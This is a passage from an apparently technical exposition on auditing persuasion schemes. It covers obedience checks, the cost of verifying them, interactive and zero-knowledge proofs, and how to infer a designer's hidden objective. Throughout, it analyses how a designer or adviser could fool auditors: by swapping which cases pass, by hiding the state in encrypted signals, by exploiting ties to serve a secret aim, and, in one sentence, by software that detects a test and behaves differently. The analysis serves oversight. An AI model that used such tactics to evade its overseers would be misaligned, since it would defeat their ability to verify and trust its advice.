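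Suppose an auditor can decide obedience exactly for any g. The scheme passes at g = 1/2, so k is at most 4. It fails at g = 1/4, so k is more than 2. It passes at g = 3/8, so k is 3. For a formula with 100 variables, about 100 such checks would be enough to find how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations make it true. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P and are at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast exact auditor for arbitrary programs could therefore solve all of them quickly.

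This hardness should not worry most receivers. The difficult cases depend on differences in probability as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which no client would notice, and running the program reveals any larger difference.

The auditor can establish that some programs are obedient by reading their code. One example is the method for a designer who can only sample states. It puts the true state at a random place in a list of other draws from the prior, then makes recommendations that are ε-obedient for that list. Because the true state comes from the same prior as the others, it is equally likely to be any entry in the list, so a condition that holds on average over the entries of every list also holds for real states. The program is therefore ε-obedient for every prior and any number of draws, though drawing too few lowers the designer's payoff.

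### Public signals that never repeat

Under a public signal, the auditor has to check obedience separately for each announcement, which is manageable if there are few of them. Suppose there are 50 equally likely announcements and 1,000 receivers. The auditor then has 50,000 sums to check and needs 800 × ln(50,000/0.01), or about 12,340, occurrences of each announcement, which takes about 617,000 rounds. Dughmi's bound helps because it shows that a designer never needs more announcements than there are states.

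But a designer may use many more announcements than it needs. If almost every announcement is new, the auditor cannot count how often each one accompanied each state to estimate the belief it should induce. The next example, which has no published source, shows that other statistical methods fail too.

Ann is one of 31 receivers. The state is good with probability 0.6, and she gains 1 by acting in the good state and loses 1 by acting in the bad one. The other 30 do not care what they do. Every announcement tells Ann to act and gives the others one of about a billion patterns of recommendations.

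- Under the first scheme, the designer picks the pattern at random whatever the state. Ann's belief stays at 0.6, and she gains 0.2 on average by acting.
- Under the second scheme, the designer has secretly marked a random 60 percent of patterns "good" and the rest "bad". It picks a good pattern in the good state and a bad one in the bad state. Each pattern now gives the state away, so Ann should refuse after 40 percent of announcements.

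Only the first scheme is obedient, but the two produce records that look the same until some pattern occurs twice. The first repetition takes about 41,000 rounds on average, and would take about 10¹⁵ with 100 other receivers. Even then, a single repetition is weak evidence of which scheme produced the record.

The failure under the second scheme is also less harmful than it sounds, because obedience assumes that Ann knows the scheme, including the marking. If she has only the record, she cannot tell good patterns from bad ones, and acting still gains her 0.2 on average. Only someone who has the marking could do better.

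Publishing the program may not help either. A designer could make the pattern an encryption of the state, using a public key and a private key that only the designer holds. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, neither Ann nor the auditor could extract the state in reasonable time. A receiver with unlimited computing power could extract it, and obedience is defined in terms of such a receiver.

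### What an auditor can still test about public signals

The auditor can always average over announcements. For receiver i, add the obedience condition for "act" over every set S that contains her:

Σ_{S containing i} Σ_θ λ(θ) π(θ, S) uᵢ(θ) ≥ 0.

This is the same as the private condition, so 4,239 rounds are enough to test it together with the matching condition for "don't act". A scheme that passes both tests satisfies Xu's condition for adopting an adviser as a whole, up to sampling error. Individual announcements may still harm the receiver, as they do when the professor publishes the private letters.

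A finer test checks whether a receiver would do better by following some simple rule, such as "refuse when fewer than half of the others should act", than by obeying. For each rule, the auditor counts uᵢ(θ) in rounds where the rule tells the receiver to refuse a recommendation to act, counts 0 otherwise, and averages over all rounds. A clearly negative average shows that the receiver would gain by using the rule. For a million rules and one receiver, 800 × ln(10⁸), or about 14,740, rounds keep the error in every average below 0.05 with 99 percent confidence. The auditor has to choose the rules before looking at the data, since some rule will always fit past rounds by chance. This calculation again has no published source in the signalling literature.

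No practical list of rules includes Ann's secret marking, so the second scheme would pass. But the test still protects a receiver against losses she could have avoided by following a rule on the list, and those are the losses she could realistically have prevented.

The check becomes much stronger if the designer's software can also compute π(θ, S), the probability of a given announcement in each state. The auditor can then run the scheme and compute every receiver's sum exactly for the announcement it produces. If 459 random announcements all pass, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that less than 1 percent of announcements fail, weighted by how often they occur, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. With 1,000 receivers and 50 states, this takes about 23 million multiplications. An auditor who can influence the software's design should therefore ask for these probabilities as well as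 the recommendations.

### When receivers affect one another

With externalities, the individual probabilities xᵢ(θ) no longer settle obedience. Under the landlord's scheme, each baker hears "open" with probability 1/2 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low, and never at the same time as the other. Her obedience sum is 0. If the landlord kept these probabilities but drew the two recommendations independently, she would sometimes open next to a rival, and her sum would be

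0.4 × 1/2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1/3 × (−5/3) = −1/3.

Her average payoff is zero when demand is high, where the rival opens half the time, and −5/3 when demand is low. A baker who knows only how often she hears "open" in each state cannot tell the two schemes apart.

Sampling still works for an auditor who sees everyone's recommendations and can compute what a receiver would have earned by choosing differently. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the difference between two payoffs lies between −2 and 2, so the test needs four times as many rounds. The auditor must also compare each recommended action with each alternative, for each receiver. With 1,000 drivers and ten routes each, that means 90,000 comparisons, and estimating the average loss per round to within 0.05 takes about 51,000 rounds. A driver cannot run this test alone because she does not see the other drivers' recommendations.

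An exact check requires expected payoffs, and the direct way to compute them is to go through every combination of actions. With k actions each, as *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) notes, that takes on the order of kⁿ evaluations. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, identified when there is a shortcut. Their condition has two parts:

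- the numbers of players and actions are at most polynomial in the length of the game's description;
- a fast algorithm computes any player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently.

Road traffic meets the second part because a driver's expected delay is quick to compute. Her delay depends on how many others use her road. An algorithm can find the probability of each possible number by starting with no other drivers and adding them one at a time, updating the probabilities at each step. With 100 drivers, this takes about 5,000 small updates per road, instead of a sum over at least 2⁹⁹ combinations. In games on a network, where each player's payoff depends on a few neighbours, the calculation only has to go through the neighbours' actions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that expected payoffs are easy to compute in most compactly described games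 that come up in computer science.

The condition covers independent choices, but useful schemes correlate them. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method produces correlation by mixing plans in which the choices are independent. *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) describes a mediator who picks one of a moderate number of plans at random, then draws each player's action independently according to that plan. Within a plan, a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from her own, so the fast algorithm applies. Her obedience sum for the whole scheme is a weighted average of the sums for the individual plans.

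Their games have no hidden state, but the check extends easily to signalling. The auditor repeats the calculation in every state and weights the results by the prior. This extension is derived here and is not a published theorem. With ten states, 20 plans per state, 100 drivers and three routes, the auditor computes 60,000 expected payoffs and then checks every driver exactly.

Obedience is worth checking even when a scheme comes from a respected algorithm. According to its title, the paper on exchangeable equilibria identifies a flaw in the claim that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's original method finds exact equilibria. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) then addressed the problem of computing exact equilibria for the same class of games.

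Without the shortcut, even a trivial scheme can be hard to check exactly, because the payoffs can be hard to average. Schoenebeck and Vadhan, in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, study games in which a Boolean circuit computes the payoffs. Suppose all players but one toss fair coins, and the circuit pays the remaining player 1 for some combinations of tosses and 0 for the rest. That player's expected payoff is the share of combinations that pay 1, so computing it exactly is the same counting problem as before.

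### Whether the designer follows the announced scheme

Checking an announced scheme is useless if the designer uses a different one. How much receivers can learn from statistical tests of published code depends on whether the tests use the states or only the signals.

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study receivers who see only how often each message occurs. A dealer sells used cars at a fixed price. Thirty percent of the cars are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 from a bad one. The dealer gets 2 for each car it sells, 1 for each good car it keeps, and 0 for each bad car it keeps. It announces the prosecutor's scheme, in which every good car passes inspection and so do 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers see that 60 percent of cars pass, as promised.

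The dealer can now fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place. The pass rate is still 60 percent.

| | Announced scheme | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that pass | 60% | 60% |
| Good cars among those that pass | 50% | 0% |
| Dealer's average payoff per car | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Buyer's average payoff per car | 0 | −0.6 |

No amount of data on pass rates would reveal the swap. But buyers who understand the dealer's incentives would expect it, and Lin and Liu show that no cars sell in this example if the dealer can commit only to the pass rate.

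They call a scheme credible if the designer cannot gain by any change that preserves the frequency of each message. Let v(θ, a) be the designer's payoff in state θ when the receiver takes action a. The scheme is credible exactly when, for every sequence of state-action pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₖ, aₖ) that occur under it,

v(θ₁, a₁) + v(θ₂, a₂) + … + v(θₖ, aₖ) ≥ v(θ₁, a₂) + v(θ₂, a₃) + … + v(θₖ, a₁).

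The right side moves each action to the neighbouring state, which leaves the frequency of every action unchanged. The dealer gets 2 + 0 = 2 when the good car sells and the bad car does not, but 1 + 2 = 3 when the bad car sells instead, so the condition fails. If a school wants employers to hire its graduates and gets 2 for a strong student and 1 for a weak one, the same exchange lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, so it has no reason to cheat. Lin and Liu prove that at least one optimal scheme is credible when the receiver has two actions and better states make both parties favour the same action more.

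If the designer's payoff depends only on the action, every obedient scheme is credible in this sense, because an exchange does not change that payoff. The prosecutor has such a payoff, and his case shows how weak this protection is. He could return g for no guilty defendants and for 6/7 of innocent ones. The conviction rate would still be 60 percent, but the judge would be right in only 10 percent of cases instead of 70. The prosecutor is indifferent between the two schemes, so even the slightest undisclosed interest in protecting the guilty would lead him to switch. Unlike testing obedience, testing credibility therefore requires knowing the designer's true objective.

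Inspecting a few cases can reveal departures from the announced scheme that signal frequencies don't show. Suppose the dealer's scheme implies that half the cars that pass are good. If a mechanic takes apart seven of these cars, chosen at random, the chance that all are bad under that scheme is 1/128. An auditor with a small budget should therefore check the true state in some past cases before collecting more signals.

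Lin and Liu's extension to several receivers covers only public messages. With private signals, a designer can also deviate in a way that no receiver can notice alone. In the example with nine receivers, the designer might announce independent recommendations but secretly send anti-correlated ones. Every receiver would hear "act" as often as announced in each state, and the designer's payoff would rise from 0.69 to 1. This can harm someone only when there are externalities, as in the example of the two bakers. The auditor can detect it only by comparing the receivers' records side by side.

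## What a designer can prove to weaker receivers

A designer that wants receivers to trust its advice can attach a proof. A receiver with a laptop may be able to check the proof even if finding it took enormous computing power. Whether this works depends on what the designer claims.

| Claim | What a short proof contains | Should one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme is obedient | A compact list of signals and their probabilities | Yes for some optimal scheme, but not for every program |
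| It reaches a stated value | The same list and the objective | Yes, if the objective is quick to evaluate |
| No scheme does better | Numbers that establish an upper bound | Yes in easy cases, but not in general for NP-hard ones |
| It serves the receivers | Their average payoffs with and without the adviser | Yes for payoffs, but not for the designer's motives |

### A scheme as its own proof

Suppose 999 clients have the colouring payoffs, and an adviser says it can persuade a third of them on average with a public signal. There are about 10⁴⁷⁶ ways to colour 999 vertices with three colours, so a client can't find a good scheme by trying every colouring. But if the adviser publishes three groups of 333, a client only has to check that no two members of the same group are linked, which takes 165,834 look-ups.

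If the groups pass the check, two of the claims follow. Announcing the colour of a valid group is obedient, and the scheme's value is at least 1/3 for any three groups. The proof depends on the prior and the clients' payoffs being right, but not on the adviser's honesty or how it found the groups.

Other designers can do the same, because some optimal scheme always has a short description, whether signals are private or public. But a designer that uses a complicated program instead of a short list may have no short proof of exact obedience.

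### Proving that no scheme does better

To prove that a scheme is optimal, a designer has to rule out all the others. In the prosecutor's case, let a be the probability that the defendant is guilty and convicted, and b the probability that he is innocent and convicted. The prosecutor's linear program is:

maximise a + b

subject to a ≤ 0.3, b ≤ 0.7 and b − a ≤ 0.

The last condition is the judge's obedience. The prosecutor can prove that 0.6 is the maximum by publishing the multipliers 2, 0 and 1. Anyone can multiply the three conditions by these numbers and add them up:

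2a + (b − a) ≤ 0.6, so a + b ≤ 0.6.

The multipliers solve the dual program, and every linear program with an optimum has such a certificate. With private signals, Dughmi and Xu's dual needs only one number per receiver and one per state, or 32 numbers for 30 receivers and two states. To check them, the auditor has to solve the set-choosing task in each state, which is quick for anonymous objectives but intractable for submodular ones.

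Certificates for public signals can be far longer, because they need a separate dual variable for each receiver under every possible announcement. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* gives this dual for its client with n yes-or-no questions. It has a variable for each question under each list of recommended answers, which makes 384 variables when n = 6 and about 32 billion when n = 30.

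A shorter certificate gives one number y(θ) for each state. If the designer's payoff is at most Σ_θ p(θ) y(θ) for every belief p it could produce, then no scheme is worth more than Σ_θ λ(θ) y(θ), because beliefs average out to the prior λ. For the 999 clients, setting every y(θ) to 1/3 would prove that the three groups are optimal. But the auditor would have to confirm that no announcement persuades more than 333 clients, which means confirming that no larger group is free of links.

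Sometimes a simple argument proves that no larger group exists. The octahedron splits into two triangles of linked receivers, and at most one member of each triangle can act, so at most two receivers can act together. This argument is weaker for five receivers linked in a ring. At most two of them can act together, but covering the ring takes three linked pairs, so the argument only proves a limit of three.

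Complexity theory suggests that short proofs don't exist in every case. NP's counterpart, coNP, contains the questions for which "no" has a short, checkable proof. "Is there a scheme worth at least 1/3?" is in NP, because the scheme itself is the proof. If "no" always had a short proof too, this NP-hard question would also be in coNP, and the two classes would be equal. Most computer scientists believe they differ, although this is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

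The same reasoning applies to rough bounds on the value of the best scheme. On the graphs from Khot and Saket's theorem, the best public scheme is worth either about 1/9 or less than 1/6,561. If every instance had a short proof bounding the optimum to within a factor of 100, that proof would show the auditor which kind of graph it had. So unless NP = coNP, some instances have no such proof. An adviser's failure to prove that its scheme is optimal therefore doesn't show whether a better one exists.

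Receivers rarely need the claim that a scheme is optimal, since an optimal scheme may leave them with no gain. The claim matters more to someone who hires the adviser to persuade others and wants to know whether a rival could do better.

### Questioning a stronger prover

An auditor can learn more by asking questions than by reading a fixed proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a strong prover random questions, and if the prover's claim is false, the verifier can almost certainly refute one of the answers. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found such a protocol for counting problems, which make exact obedience hard to check when the scheme is an arbitrary program.

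Take the earlier program that recommends acting in the bad state if "(a or b) and not c" is true for three random bits. The designer claims that this holds for three of the eight combinations. Both sides rewrite the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false:

G(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − c).

1. The designer adds up G over both values of b and c, leaving a open, and sends the result, a + 1. The auditor puts in a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
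2. The auditor picks a random number for a, say 5. The designer must now justify 5 + 1 = 6, and sends 5 − 4b. Putting in b = 0 and b = 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The auditor picks b = 7, which gives −23. The designer sends −23(1 − c), and the values at c = 0 and c = 1 add up to −23.
4. The auditor picks c = 2, which gives 23, and works out G(5, 7, 2) without help. It is also 23, so the auditor accepts.

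If the designer claimed four combinations, it would have to send a different line in the first step, such as 2a + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the auditor picks that point, the designer must justify another false number, which the auditor detects in the last step. If the auditor picks each number from a million possibilities, the lie succeeds with probability at most three in a million. With 100 variables, the auditor needs 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

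*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) credits Shamir with working out exactly what a prover with unlimited computing power can establish through interaction. This includes the answer to every question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A designer can therefore prove interactively that no other scheme does better, even where no short written proof exists.

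The designer still needs enough computing power to find the answer. For n clients with the colouring payoffs, it has to add up roughly 2ⁿ terms. The stronger designer in the earlier comparison, which can run 2⁵⁶ steps, could handle about 50 clients at most. The auditor could settle the question alone for about 36 clients, so the method helps only with groups of between about 36 and 50. For tractable problems, researchers have developed "doubly efficient" proofs, which *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (2020) defines as having a polynomial-time prover and an almost-linear-time verifier.

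An alternative that requires less work is to pay the designer for accuracy. *Neural Interactive Proofs* attributes this idea, known as rational proofs, to Azar and Micali. For example, the designer claims what share of bit combinations make the formula true. The receiver tries one combination at random, records 1 if the formula is true and 0 if not, and pays 1 − (result − claimed share)². The true share is 3/8, so an honest designer expects 49/64, while one that claims 1/2 expects 48/64. A designer that gains more than 1/64 from deceiving the receiver would still rather lie, so this method suits designers with little to gain from lying.

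Interactive proofs are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Argument systems are often more efficient, but according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), they rely on cryptographic assumptions that a prover with more than polynomial time can break. An auditor who faces a much more capable designer should therefore ask whether the designer is offering an interactive proof or an argument.

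### Game advice with a proof attached

*Rationality authority for provable rational behavior* (Dolev, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2011) proposes a system for players who can't work out their own best strategy. The inventor of a game advises the players to follow a particular equilibrium, which may be intractable to find, and supplies a proof that the advice is feasible and optimal. The players check this proof using standard verification procedures from reputable providers.

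The amount of computation needed depends on what the designer has to prove. Suppose two players have 1,000 actions each, and the designer advises each player how likely to make every action. To check that the advice is an equilibrium, each player can compute the expected payoff of all 1,000 of her actions against the other's advised strategy, which takes a million multiplications, and then confirm that no action does better than those she is advised to play with positive probability. Proving that no other equilibrium is better can be much harder, for the same reason as with signalling schemes.

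Dolev and colleagues' system assumes that the players trust the verification software and that the inventor has described the real game. The inventor recommends an equilibrium, and there seems to be no published version for signalling schemes. Extending the system to signalling schemes is straightforward when obedience is easy to check, because the proof is then a list of sums. The players would also have to agree on the prior and verify that the designer follows the scheme.

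### Proofs about a scheme that stays hidden

A designer may want to prove that its scheme is obedient without publishing the scheme. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The designer can use a standard method to prove to an auditor that the colouring is valid. The designer shuffles the names of the three colours at random and puts each client's colour in a locked box. The auditor picks two linked clients and opens their boxes. If the colouring is valid, the auditor sees two different colours in random order and learns nothing more. If it isn't, at least one linked pair has the same colour, and repeated rounds with fresh shuffles will probably expose it. The octahedron has 12 links, so 53 rounds give 99 percent confidence. If each of the 999 clients has 60 links, the auditor needs about 138,000 rounds for the same confidence.

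The public announcements soon reveal the colouring. A hidden scheme is more useful when signals are private, because they reveal much less about the whole scheme.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, apply such proofs to mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reports into outcomes, as an auction turns bids into a sale. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The designer publishes a sealed version of the mechanism. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that nobody loses on average by taking part and that honest reports are in everyone's interest.
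2. The players make their reports.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the sealed mechanism produces it from these reports.

In one example, a seller charges one price for a half chance of getting an item and another for the remaining half. A buyer who reports a value less than twice the first price gets nothing. Honest reporting is best for every buyer exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. With prices of 6 and 2, a buyer who values the item at 10 gets nothing if she says so, but gets it for 8 if she claims a value of 12. The seller can prove that the first price is no higher than the second without revealing either price.

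Numbers take the place of locked boxes. Suppose the seller wants to seal a single bit, and both sides work with remainders after division by 23. The seller picks a secret exponent, then publishes that power of 2 to seal a 0 or that power of 3 to seal a 1. If the seller publishes 12, the bit could be 1, because 3⁴ = 81 leaves a remainder of 12, or 0, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves the same remainder. The buyer therefore can't work out the bit from the published number, even with unlimited computing power.

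However, a seller that knows both exponents can later open the seal either way. Real systems prevent this by using numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to find the other exponent. Quantum computers may be able to find it, and Canetti and colleagues note that designers would then have to base the protocol on other hard problems.

In this example, extra computing power threatens the receiver's protection, not the designer's secret. Canetti and colleagues guarantee that the designer can't cheat unless it has enormous computing power, such as more than all the world's computers combined. A designer that is merely a million times faster is not a danger, because users can easily raise the security level. But a designer that has secretly discovered a better algorithm for the underlying problem could cheat undetected.

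The protection takes honest users little computing time, which grows almost in proportion to the length of the mechanism, the length of the proof and the time it takes to run the mechanism. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, a 2026 revision, says that the simple auction examples could run on a smartwatch. The protocol needs public random bits that nobody can manipulate, and the designer must be able to state the property formally.

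The 2023 version also sketches a scheme close to signalling, except that the principal has no hidden state to reveal. The principal would seal a rule that turns random bits into recommended actions, and prove that the recommendations are obedient. The principal would then privately send each player her recommendation, with a proof that it follows from the sealed rule and the random bits. The result is a correlated equilibrium that only the principal knows.

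A signalling scheme also takes the state as an input, and cryptography can't show that the designer entered the true one. The used-car dealer could seal an honest inspection rule, enter "good" for every bad car, and produce a valid proof for every certificate. Receivers would need a trusted source for the state, such as a laboratory that digitally signs its readings, or spot checks like the mechanic's. With such a source, these proofs could plausibly work for signalling, but there appears to be no published protocol that does this.

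### Proofs about distributions known only through samples

When an auditor has only a record of states and signals, the designer's claim is about the probability distribution that produced the record. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) gives a protocol in which an untrusted prover helps a verifier check that an unknown distribution is close to having a claimed property. The protocol works for every property that a computer can decide in polynomial time from a full list of the probabilities. Near-obedience is such a property, so an auditor could in principle use the protocol to check a signalling scheme.

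Without a prover, checking even simple properties can take a number of samples roughly proportional to k, the number of possible outcomes. Herman and Rothblum's protocol reduces this to roughly √k. In the earlier example with Ann and 30 other receivers, there are about a billion patterns and two states, so k is about 2.1 billion and √k is about 46,000. With 100 other receivers, √k is about 10¹⁵, which is too many samples for the protocol to be practical. The protocol is also an argument system, so it doesn't protect against a prover that can break the cryptography. And because it only shows that the distribution is close to an obedient one, a rare but very harmful recommendation could still pass.

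*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument by Chiesa and Gur that, for some claims, no prover can much reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. Suppose the prover claims that all k outcomes are equally likely. The verifier already knows how an honest prover would answer questions about that distribution, so it could supply the answers itself. It therefore needs as many samples with the prover as it would alone, which is on the order of √k.

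The same argument applies to Ann's case. The designer claims to pick patterns at random regardless of the state, and an auditor could produce an honest designer's answers itself. So even if the designer cooperates, the auditor still has to wait tens of thousands of rounds for a pattern to repeat.

Canonne and colleagues show that a prover can establish the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, to a verifier who takes only a constant number of samples, however large k is. Their protocol also reveals almost nothing else about the distribution, whereas earlier protocols revealed a great deal.

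Ann's case is similar. Suppose the auditor runs the designer's program privately and shows the designer ten of the patterns it produces, without the states. If the designer has secretly marked the patterns, it can name all ten states. If the patterns contain no information, its best guess is always "good", which is right all ten times with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A designer can therefore prove with ten patterns that its signals reveal the state, but it has no comparably easy way to prove that they don't.

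This test works only if the designer hasn't seen the auditor's samples. The theory of distribution proofs also assumes this, but the assumption fails for ordinary signalling records because the designer sent every signal and may remember the state behind each one. An auditor who wants to use these protocols should therefore ask for the program and run it privately.

*Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that have a conditional oracle, which draws samples only from a part of the distribution that the verifier selects. To check a public announcement, an auditor needs to sample the states behind it, and a fully general oracle would make this possible. But a program that turns states into announcements usually can't run in reverse, so the designer would have to build in a way to do this sampling.

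### Why a proof of obedience leaves the objective open

Without externalities, a designer can prove how well its scheme serves the receivers, measured by their average payoffs. No scheme gives a receiver more than full disclosure does, and her payoff under full disclosure can be computed with one short sum. The seed company could prove that its sales-maximising forecast gives the four farmers 2 in total, the same as with no forecast, while full disclosure would give them 4.2. The company can therefore prove that its forecast is obedient, but anyone can also prove that it gives the farmers less than half of what they would get from full disclosure.

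With externalities, full disclosure may not be best for the receivers, and the best scheme may be hard to find. A navigation service trying to prove that its public signals minimise travel time would face the same obstacle as a designer trying to prove its scheme optimal.

None of this proves what the designer wants, because the obedience conditions don't include the designer's objective. The prosecutor's test, which maximises convictions, and full disclosure, which maximises correct verdicts, both satisfy these conditions.

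Even a proof that a scheme is optimal for the designer's stated objective doesn't show that the designer has that objective, because one scheme can be optimal for several objectives. In the example with nine receivers, independent and anti-correlated recommendations both maximise the average number who act. An adviser that states this objective can therefore prove that either scheme is optimal. If it secretly wants at least one receiver to act, it will choose the anti-correlated one.

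Zero-knowledge proofs reveal even less. Canetti and colleagues' protocol guarantees that players can't tell apart two mechanisms that have the same proven properties and produce the same outcome. Canetti and colleagues note that a seller may want to hide, for example, whether it designed the mechanism to maximise welfare or revenue.

A designer could offer a stronger proof by showing that its scheme is the exact output of published software for a published objective, prior and set of payoffs. If the software also has a fixed rule for choosing among equally good schemes, the designer can't use ties to serve another aim. The designer could still do so by choosing a convenient prior or misstating the receivers' payoffs, so an auditor would have to check those inputs separately.

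## How to look for a hidden objective in the signals

A designer starts with an objective and works out which signals serve it best. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective has to solve the inverse problem of inferring the objective from a record of states and signals. Obedience tests don't help, because every obedient scheme passes them whatever its purpose. But the designer's choice among the many obedient schemes can reveal its objective. One receiver's record may be enough to narrow the possibilities, but in other cases the evidence appears only when receivers compare their records.

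### What one receiver's record reveals

Suppose an auditor knows the judge's payoffs but not who designed the test or why. The auditor later learns which defendants were guilty and finds from the record that the judge convicted all of them and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Let G be the designer's payoff from convicting a guilty defendant rather than acquitting him, and H the same for an innocent one. As before, a is the probability that the defendant is guilty and convicted, and b the probability that he is innocent and convicted. The designer maximises

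Ga + Hb, subject to a ≤ 0.3 and b ≤ a,

where b ≤ a is the judge's obedience condition. The recorded scheme has a = b = 0.3. It is optimal whenever H and G + H are both at least 0, which leaves room for very different designers.

| Designer | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor who counts convictions | 1 | 1 |
| A campaigner who wants the guilty punished and ignores the innocent | 1 | 0 |
| A persecutor who wants innocent people convicted and the guilty spared | −0.5 | 1 |

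The persecutor chooses the same test as the prosecutor because the judge convicts on a signal only if the test gives that signal for at least as many guilty people as innocent ones.

A different decision can distinguish the prosecutor from the persecutor. If the judge convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.8, each innocent conviction requires four guilty ones. The persecutor would gain 1 and lose 2 on each such group of five, so it stops informing the judge. The prosecutor keeps informing her and gets convictions in 37.5 percent of cases.

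*Revealed Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2024) proves a general version of this. If an observer knows how often a receiver chooses each action from every possible set of options, these frequencies determine the prior and both parties' payoffs, up to the scale used to measure payoffs, even if the observer sees no signals.

Jakobsen's results also suggest a test for conflicting aims. If the designer and the receiver want the same thing, an extra public signal never changes the receiver's payoff, because the designer already reveals everything useful. In every other case, some extra signal matters for some decision. A client who makes better decisions after getting an independent report therefore has reason to doubt the adviser's aims. (A well-meaning adviser who doesn't know all the facts would also fail this test. Jakobsen's model has no such adviser.)

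Another approach starts from the designer's preferences. Jakobsen (2021), in *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, shows that a designer's ranking of possible information policies identifies all the parameters of the model. Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, use a designer's choices among menus of actions to infer the designer's cost of acquiring information. A designer hiding its objective could misreport its ranking. An auditor who can run an adviser's software could instead offer it pairs of policies and record which it picks, though software that detected the test might choose differently.

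### Testing for a persuader with limited data

Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, asks what auditors can conclude from a few decisions, since they never see every possible one. The auditor knows the receiver's payoffs, the prior and how often the receiver takes each action in each state, and checks whether there is any objective for which a designer's best choice of signals could have produced this record.

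If the receiver's choices are obedient, some objective always fits the record unless we assume more, because a designer who is indifferent between all outcomes could have chosen any scheme. Mensch therefore assumes that the designer informs the receiver only if it strictly gains from this. Under that assumption, no objective fits some records.

Suppose the prosecutor's test produces beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1, each half the time. The judge convicts at 0.5 and acquits at 0.1. The designer could replace the outcome that leads to 0.1 with two others, "certainly innocent" two-thirds of the time and "no information" one-third of the time. These give beliefs of 0 and 0.3, which average to 0.1. The judge still acquits after both, so the probability of each verdict in each state and the designer's payoff are unchanged. But after "no information" the judge is back at the prior, and the designer could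 gain by running the whole test again. The original test was therefore not optimal for any designer who gains from persuasion. An auditor who finds such a record should suspect that the designer was unskilled or had no stake in the verdict.

Several decisions can be inconsistent with any single objective even if each one fits some objective. In an example from Mensch, a receiver can bet on either of two equally likely states or take a safe option. When all three options are available, the signals leave her one-third unsure of the state. When she has the safe option and either bet alone, they reveal the state. Each of these three records fits some objective, but no single objective fits them all. Mensch's full test is a set of linear inequalities, which an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time if the number of states is fixed. The test covers only one receiver.

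An auditor who sees actions but not states can infer less. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, study this case using the example of a judge whose bail decisions are on record while the defendants' true risk of reoffending is not. Suppose our judge convicts 60 percent of defendants. Her belief that a defendant is guilty must be at least 0.5 when she convicts and at most 0.5 when she acquits, so the prior must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. If the auditor knows that the prior is 0.3, only the prosecutor's scheme fits. At a conviction rate of 50 percent, the same prior would allow any scheme that convicts between 83 and 100 percent of the guilty.

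Doval and colleagues point out that if the auditor knows neither the prior nor the payoffs, any frequencies are consistent with an indifferent judge. The method also assumes that the receiver responds correctly to the true scheme, so it would miss the used-car dealer's swap.

### Equal odds, different objectives

With many receivers, the objective may affect only how the designer combines the recommendations. Suppose the nine receivers in the earlier example are officials who can each license a product, which is safe with probability 0.1. All nine hear "license" for a safe product. For an unsafe one, each official can hear "license" with probability 1/9 and still be willing to follow the recommendation, and the designer can arrange this in several ways.

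| Scheme for unsafe products | Nobody licenses | Exactly one | Two to eight | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time: pick one official at random | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent: a separate draw for each official | 35% | 39% | 26% | almost never |
| All or none: tell all nine together, with probability 1/9 | 89% | 0 | 0 | 11% |

An official's own record of states and recommendations has exactly the same probability distribution under all three schemes, so no analysis of the record can distinguish them, however many years it covers.

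The difference matters a great deal to other people. If one licence is enough to sell the product, unsafe products always reach the market under the one-at-a-time scheme, compared with 65 percent of the time under independent signals and 11 percent under all or none.

The schemes also suit different objectives. The one-at-a-time scheme is optimal if each further licence is worth less to the designer than the last, and the all-or-none scheme is optimal if each is worth more. If every licence is worth the same, all three schemes are equally good, and independent signals are the simplest choice.

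### The pooled test

The nine officials can learn more by putting their records together. They set aside the safe products and count how many of them heard "license" for each unsafe one. If the recommendations are independent, the probability that exactly one official heard it is

9 × 1/9 × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.39.

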